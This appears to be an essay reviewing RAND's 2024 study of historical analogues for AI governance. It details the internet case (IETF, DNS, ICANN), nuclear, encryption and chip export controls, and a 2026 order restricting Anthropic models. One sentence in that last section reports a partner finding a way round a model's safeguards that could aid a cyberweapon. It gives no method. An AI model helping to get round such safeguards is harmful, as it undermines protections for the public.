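# RAND's 2024 Study of Historical Analogues for AI Governance and Its Internet Case

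## The report's question and method

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and asks which of the approaches used to govern them might suit AI. Technology governance includes the laws, standards, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use a technology. Politicians, company heads and researchers disagree about how to govern AI, and many of them reason from precedent. AI may need international inspectors if it resembles nuclear technology, for example, whereas a resemblance to the internet might favor letting engineers and companies write most of the rules.

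RAND, a non-profit American research organisation that works on public policy, published the study on 19 August 2024. Its author, Michael Vermeer, is a senior physical scientist there. The study has about thirty pages of text, grew out of a presentation and was funded by gifts from RAND supporters. RAND presented it as the first publication in a project series called "What Is AI Like?", but no second publication seems to have followed under that name. In 2025 RAND returned to the subject with *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, by Benjamin Boudreaux, Edward Geist and two co-authors. Vermeer thanks both Boudreaux and Geist for their help with the first study, which makes theirs a natural successor whether or not RAND counts it as part of the series. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, discusses the 2025 RAND report at some length.

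### Why these four technologies

Vermeer explains that he chose these four technologies because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways, and because the four differ enough to yield a range of lessons. He cites three examples of such proposals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The signatories of a 2023 statement published by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had called for openness and broad access to AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had called for a pause on large AI experiments, and he likens this pause to the moratoria that geneticists once urged on their own field.

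The first reason fits some of the cases better than others. Vermeer names nobody who wants to govern AI the way the United States governed encryption, and he presents that history as a warning. He also concedes that the Mozilla signatories did not mention the internet.

Choosing precedents because people cite them also leaves gaps. Hatz notes that the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, draws on risk management from product-safety law. Other scholars have looked to civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance for lessons about oversight. None of these is among Vermeer's four cases.

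Vermeer uses "AI" to mean generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code and other content, and includes the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. He treats even this narrower field as a family of technologies with different users, costs and risks, so different precedents might suit different branches. He adds the condition that people can in practice separate AI research and development along those lines. This condition is hard to meet because a single general-purpose model can serve both a schoolteacher and a weapons designer. Critics of the nuclear comparison often object for the same reason, arguing that AI has uses across the whole economy while nuclear weapons have only one use.

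### Three themes

Vermeer draws three themes from the histories. One is sustained consensus on norms, meaning shared expectations about how people should develop and use a technology. American intelligence officials and academics reached an understanding about encryption research around 1979, and Vermeer attributes the later failure of encryption policy largely to the collapse of that understanding. This is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Agreement is easier when few people have a stake in the outcome, and by the 1990s banks, shops and hospitals all needed encryption. That change in interests may have undone both the consensus and the policy.

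Another theme is the difference between physical assets, such as uranium or computer chips, which an inspector can locate and count, and nonphysical assets, which people can copy. Nonphysical assets include software, technical knowledge and a model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Governments can protect nonphysical assets with tools such as official secrecy and intellectual property law. Vermeer considers these tools often necessary but rarely sufficient, and finds that effective controls have concentrated on physical things. The reason is clear in the nuclear case, where inspectors can keep counting uranium year after year but a government cannot recover a secret it has lost.

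The last theme is partnership between the public and private sectors, which Vermeer regards as unavoidable for the technologies with the greatest impact. One form is private-sector-led governance, in which companies and technical bodies set the rules while government funds, assists or stands back. Vermeer's model for this is the early internet, where he describes the American government as a "funder-facilitator" that paid for early research and was an early customer but left the design to others. Another form is multistakeholder governance, in which governments, companies, civil society and technical experts share the decisions. This theme is a weaker finding than the one about physical assets, because nearly any history would support it. Vermeer uses both the success of the internet, where relations between government and industry were good, and the failure of encryption policy, where they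 were bad, to show that those relations matter.

### The comparison table

At the centre of the study is a table of four characteristics that Vermeer considers relevant to governing a technology.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to safety or national security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use (civilian and military) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* |
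| High barriers for new developers | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets open to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*In a footnote, Vermeer limits this entry to biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research.

The first row records whether the technology threatens human safety or national security. The second records whether it is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. This matters because a government with a military interest in a technology is less likely to leave the rules to others. The third row covers the money, equipment and expertise a newcomer needs to compete. Lower barriers mean more developers to watch and more people whom the rules must reach. The fourth row records whether the technology depends on physical things that a government could monitor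 or restrict.

In Vermeer's table, nuclear technology has a "Yes" in every row, and the internet is the only one of the four technologies with a "No" for risk. Much of his later advice rests on that contrast. He recommends elements of nuclear governance for AI that is dangerous, costly and physically controllable, and the internet's model for AI that poses minimal risks. Vermeer is more cautious in the text, where he writes that the internet "may pose the lowest security risks" of the four, that nobody saw overt dangers to safety or national security when it began, and that concerns about critical infrastructure came much later. The "No" therefore describes the internet in its early days. Vermeer dates the genetic engineering entry in a footnote but not the internet entry, so a reader who takes the table at face value could conclude that the internet is harmless today.

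The internet's "Yes" for controllable physical assets is open to dispute for a different reason. Encryption has a "No" in the same row, yet Vermeer describes the two technologies in almost the same terms, as nonphysical products that depend on computer hardware. The difference is that governments did manage to exert some control over the internet through the equipment that carries it. But he also remarks that governments "can likely always find some physical asset" to use as a point of control. If that is right, the row measures a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show where he drew the line. The same problem applies to AI, which is also a nonphysical product that runs on hardware.

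The "No" for dual use under genetic engineering depends on a narrow definition of the case. Vermeer excludes synthetic biology and biological weapons, reasoning that an international norm already prohibits such weapons, and his footnote ties the entry to the Asilomar period. Yet his history of genetic engineering continues to the gene-edited babies of 2018, and elsewhere he states, without limiting the claim to any period, that neither recombinant DNA technology nor human germline editing is dual use. The entry may be fair for 1975, but it is of little use to anyone worried that AI could help people make biological weapons, a risk Vermeer lists in his introduction.

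### What the method can support

The comparison is qualitative. Vermeer works from published histories and policy documents and says that his own histories are not exhaustive. He describes the characteristics he compares as a subset, chosen because one or more of the four cases share them. He sets no threshold for a "Yes" in his table and gives no row more weight than another. He deliberately gives AI no column because he thinks the answers depend on how AI develops, but this leaves the hardest part of the comparison to the reader.

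The table also has a row for only one of the themes, physical assets. It has none for consensus, although Vermeer treats consensus as decisive in case after case and says in the text that agreement about risks will help determine how best to govern AI.

With four cases, it is also hard to tell which characteristic explains an outcome. Nuclear technology and encryption have the same entries for risk and dual use but differ in the other two rows. If controls on nuclear weapons worked better than controls on encryption, the reason could be that bombs need uranium, that they are very expensive to build, or both. The distinction matters for AI because the cost of building a model of a given ability could fall while the chips remain easy to count. The link between low risk and private-sector-led governance rests on one case, the internet.

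The study's definition of governance failure skews the comparison further. Vermeer defines it as an outcome that people broadly consider adverse and that results from a breach of existing controls. This fits the case of the gene-edited babies, whose creator broke Chinese regulations, but it fits the internet poorly. There was little to breach where government chose to impose few controls, so harm that broke no rule does not count as failure. Vermeer discusses the internet's downsides but calls them trade-offs.

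RAND says its research reports present "research findings and objective analysis" and undergo rigorous peer review. Both of the reviewers Vermeer names were RAND colleagues, and the study reads more like a well-informed essay than a test of a hypothesis. Vermeer's claims are more modest than RAND's description. He concludes that AI is like all four examples and none of them, a line that RAND's *AI Governance* (2024), a newsletter for policy readers, highlighted the day after publication. He also repeats a warning from the governance researcher Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Taken literally, the warning would undercut any firm recommendation, and Vermeer accordingly makes his advice conditional, suggesting which model to consider if AI turns out to have particular features.

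### Reasoning from analogy

Maas has also studied how analogies affect policy. His *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity". It describes how such comparisons influence five things: what inventors build and investors fund, which disciplines study a technology's effects, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts apply the law. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to remedies modelled on public health. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, though it was smaller than in the "beast" group.

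Comparisons with institutions can bring in unstated assumptions. Maas argues that when people propose an IAEA or a CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) for AI, the name alone affects whether others think AI needs global governance and whether a new organisation looks feasible. Someone who asks for an "IAEA for AI" has partly assumed that AI has something like uranium to inspect. The fourth row of Vermeer's table is useful here because it requires the proposer to say whether this is true.

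Other critics would drop the nuclear comparison. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that it inflates expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the two things differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show what will not work, and make ambitious proposals thinkable because serious people once made similar ones. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history and of Vermeer's use of encryption as a warning. It gives less support to his scenarios, where the similarity has to be real because matching characteristics are the reason for borrowing a model.

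Hatz also reports limits that apply to any work of this kind. History cannot be rerun with one factor changed, and a single case proves little. With AI, the most relevant comparison may also change faster than scholars can publish. Experts were still drawing nuclear lessons for AI at a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported in March 2026, after noting that states had built and controlled nuclear technology while private companies drive AI.

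*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate RAND project that used history differently. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute ran a one-day workshop in Washington for twelve participants, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. The participants used backcasting, which means imagining themselves in a desirable future and working out how society could have got there. They received two scenarios of human flourishing in 2045. In one, AI supports a highly decentralised society with direct democracy at every level; in the other, people augmented by AI live in harmony with those who are not. They also received three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and economic growth, and on monopolies.

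The workshop used history to stretch the participants' imagination and keep it realistic. They did not have to decide which old technology AI most resembles. The case studies also brought in wages and market power, which Vermeer's table does not include. But there is little evidence that the method works. Most participants had earlier ties to RAND or the institute, the organisers supplied the scenarios, and no second group tried the exercise without the history. Lempert and colleagues call the workshop a pilot and recommend designing later ones to measure what the history adds.

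## The internet case: the report's account and the record

The internet grew out of research funded by the US Defense Department, and Vermeer starts his history there. Between 1961 and 1967, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, RAND and Britain's National Physical Laboratory separately developed the ideas behind it. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) awarded the first contracts, and the government kept funding test networks through the 1970s. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design that became TCP/IP, the protocols (shared technical rules) that let computers on different networks exchange data. Any network could join if it followed those rules, however it worked internally. Vermeer regards their paper as arguably the start of the internet.

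Engineers settled the details in Requests for Comments (RFCs), a series of documents that anyone could read and answer. Vermeer contrasts this with the more closed and formal procedures of bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The series was informal, but it too depended on public money. A graduate student, Jon Postel, kept the list of RFCs as part of his university's work under a defence contract, according to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

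In the 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, took over much of the central role. Its network, NSFNET, was a backbone, a fast national network that connected smaller ones. IBM, the telephone company MCI and Merit, a Michigan university consortium, developed it from 1987 under an NSF award. By NTIA's count, the networks it connected included more than 4,000 research and educational institutions. NSF told its regional networks to find commercial customers, which would lower costs, and designed its policies to get companies to build their own long-distance networks. In 1992 Congress authorized NSF to allow commercial activity on NSFNET, a step Vermeer leaves out. NSF stopped funding the backbone in 1995, and private networks replaced it. Since then, most technical standards have come from open bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and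 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

### How the IETF makes a standard

The IETF has no formal membership. Anyone can join a mailing list or attend a meeting, and participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers. A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post. If enough people want to work on it, a working group takes it up and revises it in public until the group's chairs judge that there is "rough consensus", meaning that the group has dealt with the objections and most participants, though not necessarily all, agree. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior participants, then asks the whole IETF for comments and decides whether to approve the text.

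An approved text becomes an RFC with the status of Proposed Standard. It can advance to Internet Standard once independent teams have built versions that work together and the protocol is widely used, but many successful protocols never advance. Some RFCs only record information or policy and are not standards.

The IETF cannot make anyone adopt its standards. Companies follow them mainly because their products would otherwise not work with everyone else's. Vermeer sees the process as an example of sustained consensus on norms, because IETF participants still share ideas openly, as the early researchers did.

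### A best case with trade-offs

Vermeer concludes that the early internet "might represent a best-case scenario" for a public-private partnership led by the private sector. Besides acting as funder and facilitator, the government put up no barriers to collaboration and deliberately handed control of standards to private organisations, even though it had a large stake in the result.

He concedes that this had drawbacks. Internet service providers have merged, and some people argue that the internet has lost its early competitive character. Governance led by the private sector can also stop governments, including the US government, from protecting their own interests. For example, he writes that the IETF once denied a US government request to change its protocols to give officials lawful access to communications. He quotes the IETF as replying that the request would "harm network security",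 reduce privacy and stifle innovation.

### The wiretapping decision of 1999–2000

The example is wrong about who asked and who gave the warning. In 1999 an IETF working group was designing a protocol for internet telephony. Telephone companies in the United States and many other countries had to be able to give the police the contents of selected calls, so manufacturers built wiretapping features into their equipment. Some members asked whether the new protocol should have such features too. In the magazine column *When in Washington*, Bradner (1999), a member of the IETF's leadership, specifically denied press reports that the FBI had raised the question.

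The IETF's managers opened a public mailing list, to which nearly 500 people subscribed, and raised the matter at a meeting in Washington that November, where 29 people spoke. In a show of hands, few people supported wiretapping features, but Bradner reported that too many abstained for the IETF to establish a rough consensus against all such work. He put the threshold for rough consensus at 80 percent or more. Two leadership committees then took over the decision and published their policy in May 2000 as RFC 2804.

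The words Vermeer quotes come from a letter sent during this debate. In *An Open Letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force*, Hill, Aftergood and colleagues (1999) urged the IETF on 8 November not to help eavesdroppers. About sixty people signed, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Most wrote as outsiders, but at least one, Steve Bellovin of AT&T, also sat on a committee that endorsed RFC 2804.

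Vermeer's source for the episode is a 2019 article by Geoff Huston in The Internet Protocol Journal. Huston does not say who made the request, and he attributes the quoted words to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group with two people among the signatories. Vermeer seems to have added the claim that the government made the request and attributed the quotation to the IETF instead.

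The IETF (2000) gave its own reasons, the first being that an international body was the wrong place to meet the demands of national laws, which differ from country to country. It also argued that wiretapping features would make protocols more complex, and that complexity tends to create security holes. Existing network features already let the police do a good deal with unencrypted traffic, and the IETF knew of no engineering solution for traffic that users had encrypted properly. It declined to say whether wiretapping was right or wrong because its participants did not agree. The security argument overlaps with the open letter, but the argument about national laws does not appear there.

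The evidence about who asked amounts to a single account from inside the IETF, because Bradner's column and RFC 2804 share whole sentences and Bradner belonged to one of the committees behind the RFC. That is a weakness, but the account is still more specific than anything Vermeer cites.

The record supports a narrower version of the example. The IETF, a private standards body, did refuse to design wiretapping into its standards, although governments had come to expect this capability from telephone networks. But governments still had other options. ETSI, a European standards institute, later wrote interception standards, though these still cause difficulties for network operators and the police, according to the article in The Internet Protocol Journal. The IETF also encouraged anyone who built wiretapping tools to publish how they worked, so that others could check them.

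The next page of Huston's article has a better example. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its protocols should resist where possible. This went well beyond declining to help, because it committed the engineers to making a government's existing practice harder. Huston doubts that it achieved much, since by then companies were tracking users on a vast scale to sell advertising. His complaint points to a drawback of private-sector-led governance that Vermeer's example doesn't show and that affects users rather than governments.

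### Domain names and the Collingridge dilemma

Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology's design cheaply but cannot yet see its effects. By the time they understand the effects, the technology is established and is difficult and expensive to change. Vermeer suggests that a different design for the Domain Name System (DNS) might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet.

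The DNS turns a name such as "example.org" into the numerical address that computers use. ARPA funded its development because keeping a single list of names had become a burden. When someone opens a website, their device sends the name to a computer called a resolver, usually run by their internet provider. The resolver finds the address and sends it back. As Huston explains in The Internet Protocol Journal, the basic protocol does not encrypt these messages or verify who is answering. Anyone on the route can read the request, and a censor can intercept it and return a false answer.

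Repairs came decades later, with *DNS Security*, from Open Rights Group, dating two methods of encrypting these messages to 2016 (DNS over TLS) and 2018 (DNS over HTTPS). Network operators can easily block DNS over TLS because it uses its own channel. DNS over HTTPS is much harder to spot because it looks like ordinary web traffic, but it lets the browser choose the resolver. Huston worried that a few large companies could see most people's browsing and dominate the naming system. Users who switch to a foreign resolver may escape their own government's censorship but may also lose the protection of its privacy laws.

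The same article has an example that fits the dilemma even more closely. Companies that store copies of websites around the world wanted to know roughly where each user was so that they could send data from somewhere nearby. They began attaching part of the user's IP address to DNS queries, which exposed more about the user to more computers. The feature was already in use when the IETF documented it, recommended that operators leave it off by default, and admitted that it would probably not have chosen this design "if we were just beginning".

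These cases support Vermeer's point that late changes are costly. They give no reason to think that governments would have designed the system better, and he does not claim this. Many governments use the DNS for surveillance and blocking, and states commonly required telephone operators to allow interception as a condition of their licences. A DNS designed under closer state control might have been easier to censor.

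### Early warnings about security

The dilemma also depends on the risks being hard to see early. Vermeer treats the lack of foreseen risks to safety and national security as the one key difference between the internet and AI, though he accepts that early developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start. He cites two works as evidence that wider concerns arose late, but one of them, Garrison and Ramamoorthy's *Privacy and Security in Data Banks*, dates from November 1970, more than three years before the TCP/IP paper.

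Even earlier, in 1967, RAND computer scientist Willis Ware warned in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* that outsiders could tap computers that served many users over communication lines, and that insiders could misuse them. This was two years before ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network and the internet's forerunner, carried its first message. Ware then chaired a task force for the department whose 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, concluded that the technology of the day could not keep classified information safe on a system open to users without security clearance. Vermeer does not cite either work.

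Ware was writing about shared computers that held secrets. He did not predict a public network on which hospitals and power stations would depend, so Vermeer's claim holds up fairly well for physical safety. It is much weaker for national security, because losing classified information is a national security risk and the Defense Department had a report on the subject in 1970.

The warnings had little effect on the early design. ARPANET's original protocols had "few if any security features", according to the editor of The Internet Protocol Journal, and engineers have spent much of the time since then adding them. The warnings probably had little effect because the first users were researchers at known institutions, who cared more about getting the network to work. If so, the early internet is a case of people setting aside known risks as well as of poor foresight.

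### What the account leaves out

Vermeer focuses on private-sector leadership and says little about who governed the internet after 1995 beyond the standards bodies and service providers. He does not name ICANN, the private non-profit body that coordinates domain names and numerical addresses, or the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where governments and others discuss internet policy under the United Nations. He also does not use the word "multistakeholder".

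Private-sector leadership became explicit American policy on 1 July 1997. In his *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997), President Bill Clinton told federal agencies that "the private sector must lead" and directed the Commerce Department to support efforts to make domain name governance private and competitive. The W3C (1997) welcomed the policy and published a note comparing its principles with the consortium's own work.

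The naming system had outgrown its informal management. Under government contracts, Postel and a few colleagues were making decisions that now affected trademarks and competition between businesses. NTIA also pointed to the growing number of users outside the United States who wanted a say. In its 1998 statement, it called for a new non-profit corporation, and ICANN was formed later that year. The agency insisted that it was dealing only with names and addresses and was not setting out a system of internet "governance", but other governments soon treated the arrangement as one.

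Their objections peaked at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference held in 2003 and 2005. The summit did not settle who should control ICANN, but it led to the creation of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The UN General Assembly made the IGF a permanent UN forum in December 2025, in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. The forum still cannot make binding decisions. In May 2026 an expert group recommended that the IGF produce more useful policy advice but stay out of negotiations, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain. DENIC adds that some participants fear a separate track for governments could turn the forum into an intergovernmental body. The next meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026.

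Leaving out these institutions makes it easy to confuse two models. The General Assembly describes internet governance as multistakeholder and expects governments to be fully involved. In August 2016 NTIA used the same word for a model in which "the private sector, not governments, takes the lead". Vermeer's account is close to NTIA's. Anyone who borrows "the internet model" for another technology would have to say which version they mean, because the two give governments very different amounts of power.

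### Whether the government was hands-off

Vermeer describes the US government as largely hands-off in decisions about how the internet should develop. This fits the standards work well but the naming system poorly, because Washington kept formal authority over naming for 18 years after ICANN's creation. ICANN did its central work under a Commerce Department contract. Verisign maintained the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .de, and could not change it without the department's authorisation. ICANN's contract expired on 1 October 2016, and NTIA released Verisign from the authorisation requirement on 20 October.

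Milton Mueller, a professor at Georgia Tech who took part in these disputes, explained the delay in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. ICANN's early years were chaotic, and few people trusted it. The Commerce Department had approved the organisation on the understanding that it would create a membership to help elect its board. ICANN delayed the elections and cut the number of elected seats. When voters chose several of its critics, the rest of the board sidelined them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. American officials concluded that they could not yet give up their oversight of it.

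Other governments asked why one state should have authority over a supposedly private body. Their pressure grew at an ITU conference in 2012 and again after Snowden's disclosures, although Mueller holds that American control of ICANN played no part in the surveillance. In 2014 the United States announced that it would give up this authority, but only if ICANN first reformed its accountability to its community. ICANN rewrote its bylaws to meet that condition. Senator Ted Cruz and others in Congress opposed the plan, arguing that it would give Russia and China control of the internet.

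Mueller supported the transition and has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the legal facts do not depend on his account. They show that the government held a veto and used its position to impose conditions, but not that it ran the naming system from day to day. In the interview, Mueller gives no example of officials blocking a change to the root zone file.

Even before 1995, the government did more than fund the internet. ARPA managed it until the early 1980s, and NSF deliberately encouraged a commercial market in long-distance networks. Vermeer himself reports NSF's role, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the government as mostly hands-off. His claim is sound if it means that officials left protocol design to engineers. As an account of how the internet was governed, it omits a public authority that stayed in place while the private institutions were still proving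 themselves.

ICANN has operated without that authority since 2016. In Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, a summary of Mueller's book on the transition, Mueller praises ICANN for refusing to remove Russian domain names from the internet after the invasion of Ukraine, but criticises its cumbersome policymaking and its slow response to European privacy law. The attempted sale of the registry for .org, the domain that many charities use, raised the question of accountability again.

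## The three comparison cases: nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering

The US government wanted the internet to spread. In the other three histories that Vermeer compares with AI, a government or a scientific community tried to restrict a technology, with mixed results.

### Nuclear technology

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and of related technical information. It also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses. Despite these restrictions, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

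In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and the IAEA followed in 1957. Under the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Exporting countries also coordinate their rules on sales of nuclear material and equipment through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1974, and a 1987 arrangement restricts trade in missiles that could carry warheads.

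President John F. Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Dozens of states could have built them, but only ten have, and one, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. As counterevidence, Vermeer lists North Korea's programme, Russian threats during the war in Ukraine and the modernisation of existing arsenals. He accepts that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of weapons, although it produced much of today's inspection system. Kennedy's forecast is a weak baseline, because some of the states he had in mind might have decided against the bomb without any treaty.

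The nuclear case supports Vermeer's point about physical assets, because controls worked much better on materials, tests and delivery systems than on knowledge, which a determined country could rediscover on its own. Vermeer adds that American officials held on to the idea of a monopoly for years after it became implausible, and he suspects that sole ownership of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) would be just as unrealistic.

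He also credits a consensus about the danger, which Hiroshima and Nagasaki made vivid. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls that story too simple. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to set up after the war, and several of the people involved doubted that they could stop the spread of weapons. States adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. Röhrlich also disputes the common view that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. She writes that most proliferation crises were arguments about where that line lay.

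### AI chips as a counterpart to uranium

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips by their published speed. Data centres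 that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there could pass them on. Many American companies are exempt from this requirement.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)) says the purpose is to bring the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. This is difficult because a company in Shanghai can use a chip in Malaysia without touching it, which is impossible with uranium. Officials therefore need to know who a data centre's customers are as well as where its chips are. The rule has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors and depends heavily on what exporters know about their buyers. Unlike the Non-Proliferation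 Treaty, which was a bargain, it denies China a technology and offers nothing in return.

### The debate over the nuclear analogy

Hatz sorted the works in her systematic review by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. Chips come up repeatedly as the thing to control. But Sastry and colleagues, in one of the studies she covers, point out that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing a trained model spreads the capability in a way that has no nuclear parallel. Baker is more hopeful, arguing in another study that checking compliance could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods early.

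Most works on an "IAEA for AI" express doubt that anyone could copy the agency directly. They cite its trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement about the risks. Hatz found more optimism in the studies of domestic safety, which cover nuclear power stations rather than bombs. One proposal would require AI developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below a set limit, as nuclear operators must. Vermeer leaves out the history of domestic nuclear safety, although that model may be easier to borrow because it needs no agreement between rival powers.

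Horowitz and Kahn give two reasons for rejecting the non-proliferation framework, besides the usual objection that AI has uses throughout the economy. First, AI has no input that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold, since smugglers have moved advanced chips into China and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Second, AI's strategic value increases gradually, whereas even an old and crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position immediately. They think export controls delay the spread of a general-purpose technology rather than stop it, and would prefer to build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

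Their point about chips is the strongest, and the November rule partly supports it, because Washington had to extend its controls to stop companies from evading them. But nuclear suppliers also had to tighten their rules over time, and they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. A control that some evade may still be worth having if the delay it causes is useful.

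### Encryption products

Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government activity. Then computers gave companies a reason to protect their data, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and make its work harder. It tried and failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research, then tried to use the export rules for weapons instead. An engineering society was warned that a symposium on cryptography would break those rules, and Congress held hearings after the press reported the warning.

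In 1979 the NSA changed its approach and, with the NSF and the American Council on Education, began talking to academics. They agreed that the government had a legitimate need to review some cryptography research, and that this review should have limits.

For the next two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions. Companies could not sell products above a certain strength abroad without an exemption, granted for example to products that used key escrow, which keeps a copy of the decryption key for authorised officials. Meanwhile commercial demand for encryption grew. In 1996 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and court cases on free-speech grounds weakened the controls further, and within a few years the government had dropped most of them.

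Vermeer thinks the policy very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but the determined users whom the NSA probably worried about most could still get it. The NSA also lost much of the trust it had gained. The controls weakened security by slowing the use of encryption at home and leading engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which caused problems long after the controls ended. Researchers traced a flaw in secure web connections to these options in 2015, and in 2023 they were implicated in flaws in a radio system used by emergency services. The economic harm is less certain. Vermeer cites only "some evidence" that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and it comes from the 1996 report, which appeared while the controls were still in force.

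RAND's 2024 study advises policymakers to be wary of any system that depends substantially on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and of policies that set national security against economic strength.

### Model weights and the June 2026 order

The United States has since tried such controls twice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Federal Register notice limited the new control on weights to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 chip rule tightened controls on hardware and formally removed the control on weights.

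The other attempt was more abrupt. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its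 powerful AI models* (2026).

Several people thought the encryption dispute was returning. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls in court in the 1990s, argued that restrictions on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called the legal grounds for such a worldwide licence requirement "without precedent".

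The order's costs resemble those of the encryption policy, but the order worked immediately. Encryption software ran on its users' own computers, so the government could not recall a copy that had gone abroad. Fable's users reached it over the internet, while the weights stayed on servers under Anthropic's control. A model's weights are a nonphysical asset, yet a government can cut off access to them for as long as one company holds the only copies. Vermeer's distinction between physical and nonphysical assets does not account for this. For AI, whether the developer has published the weights matters at least as much.

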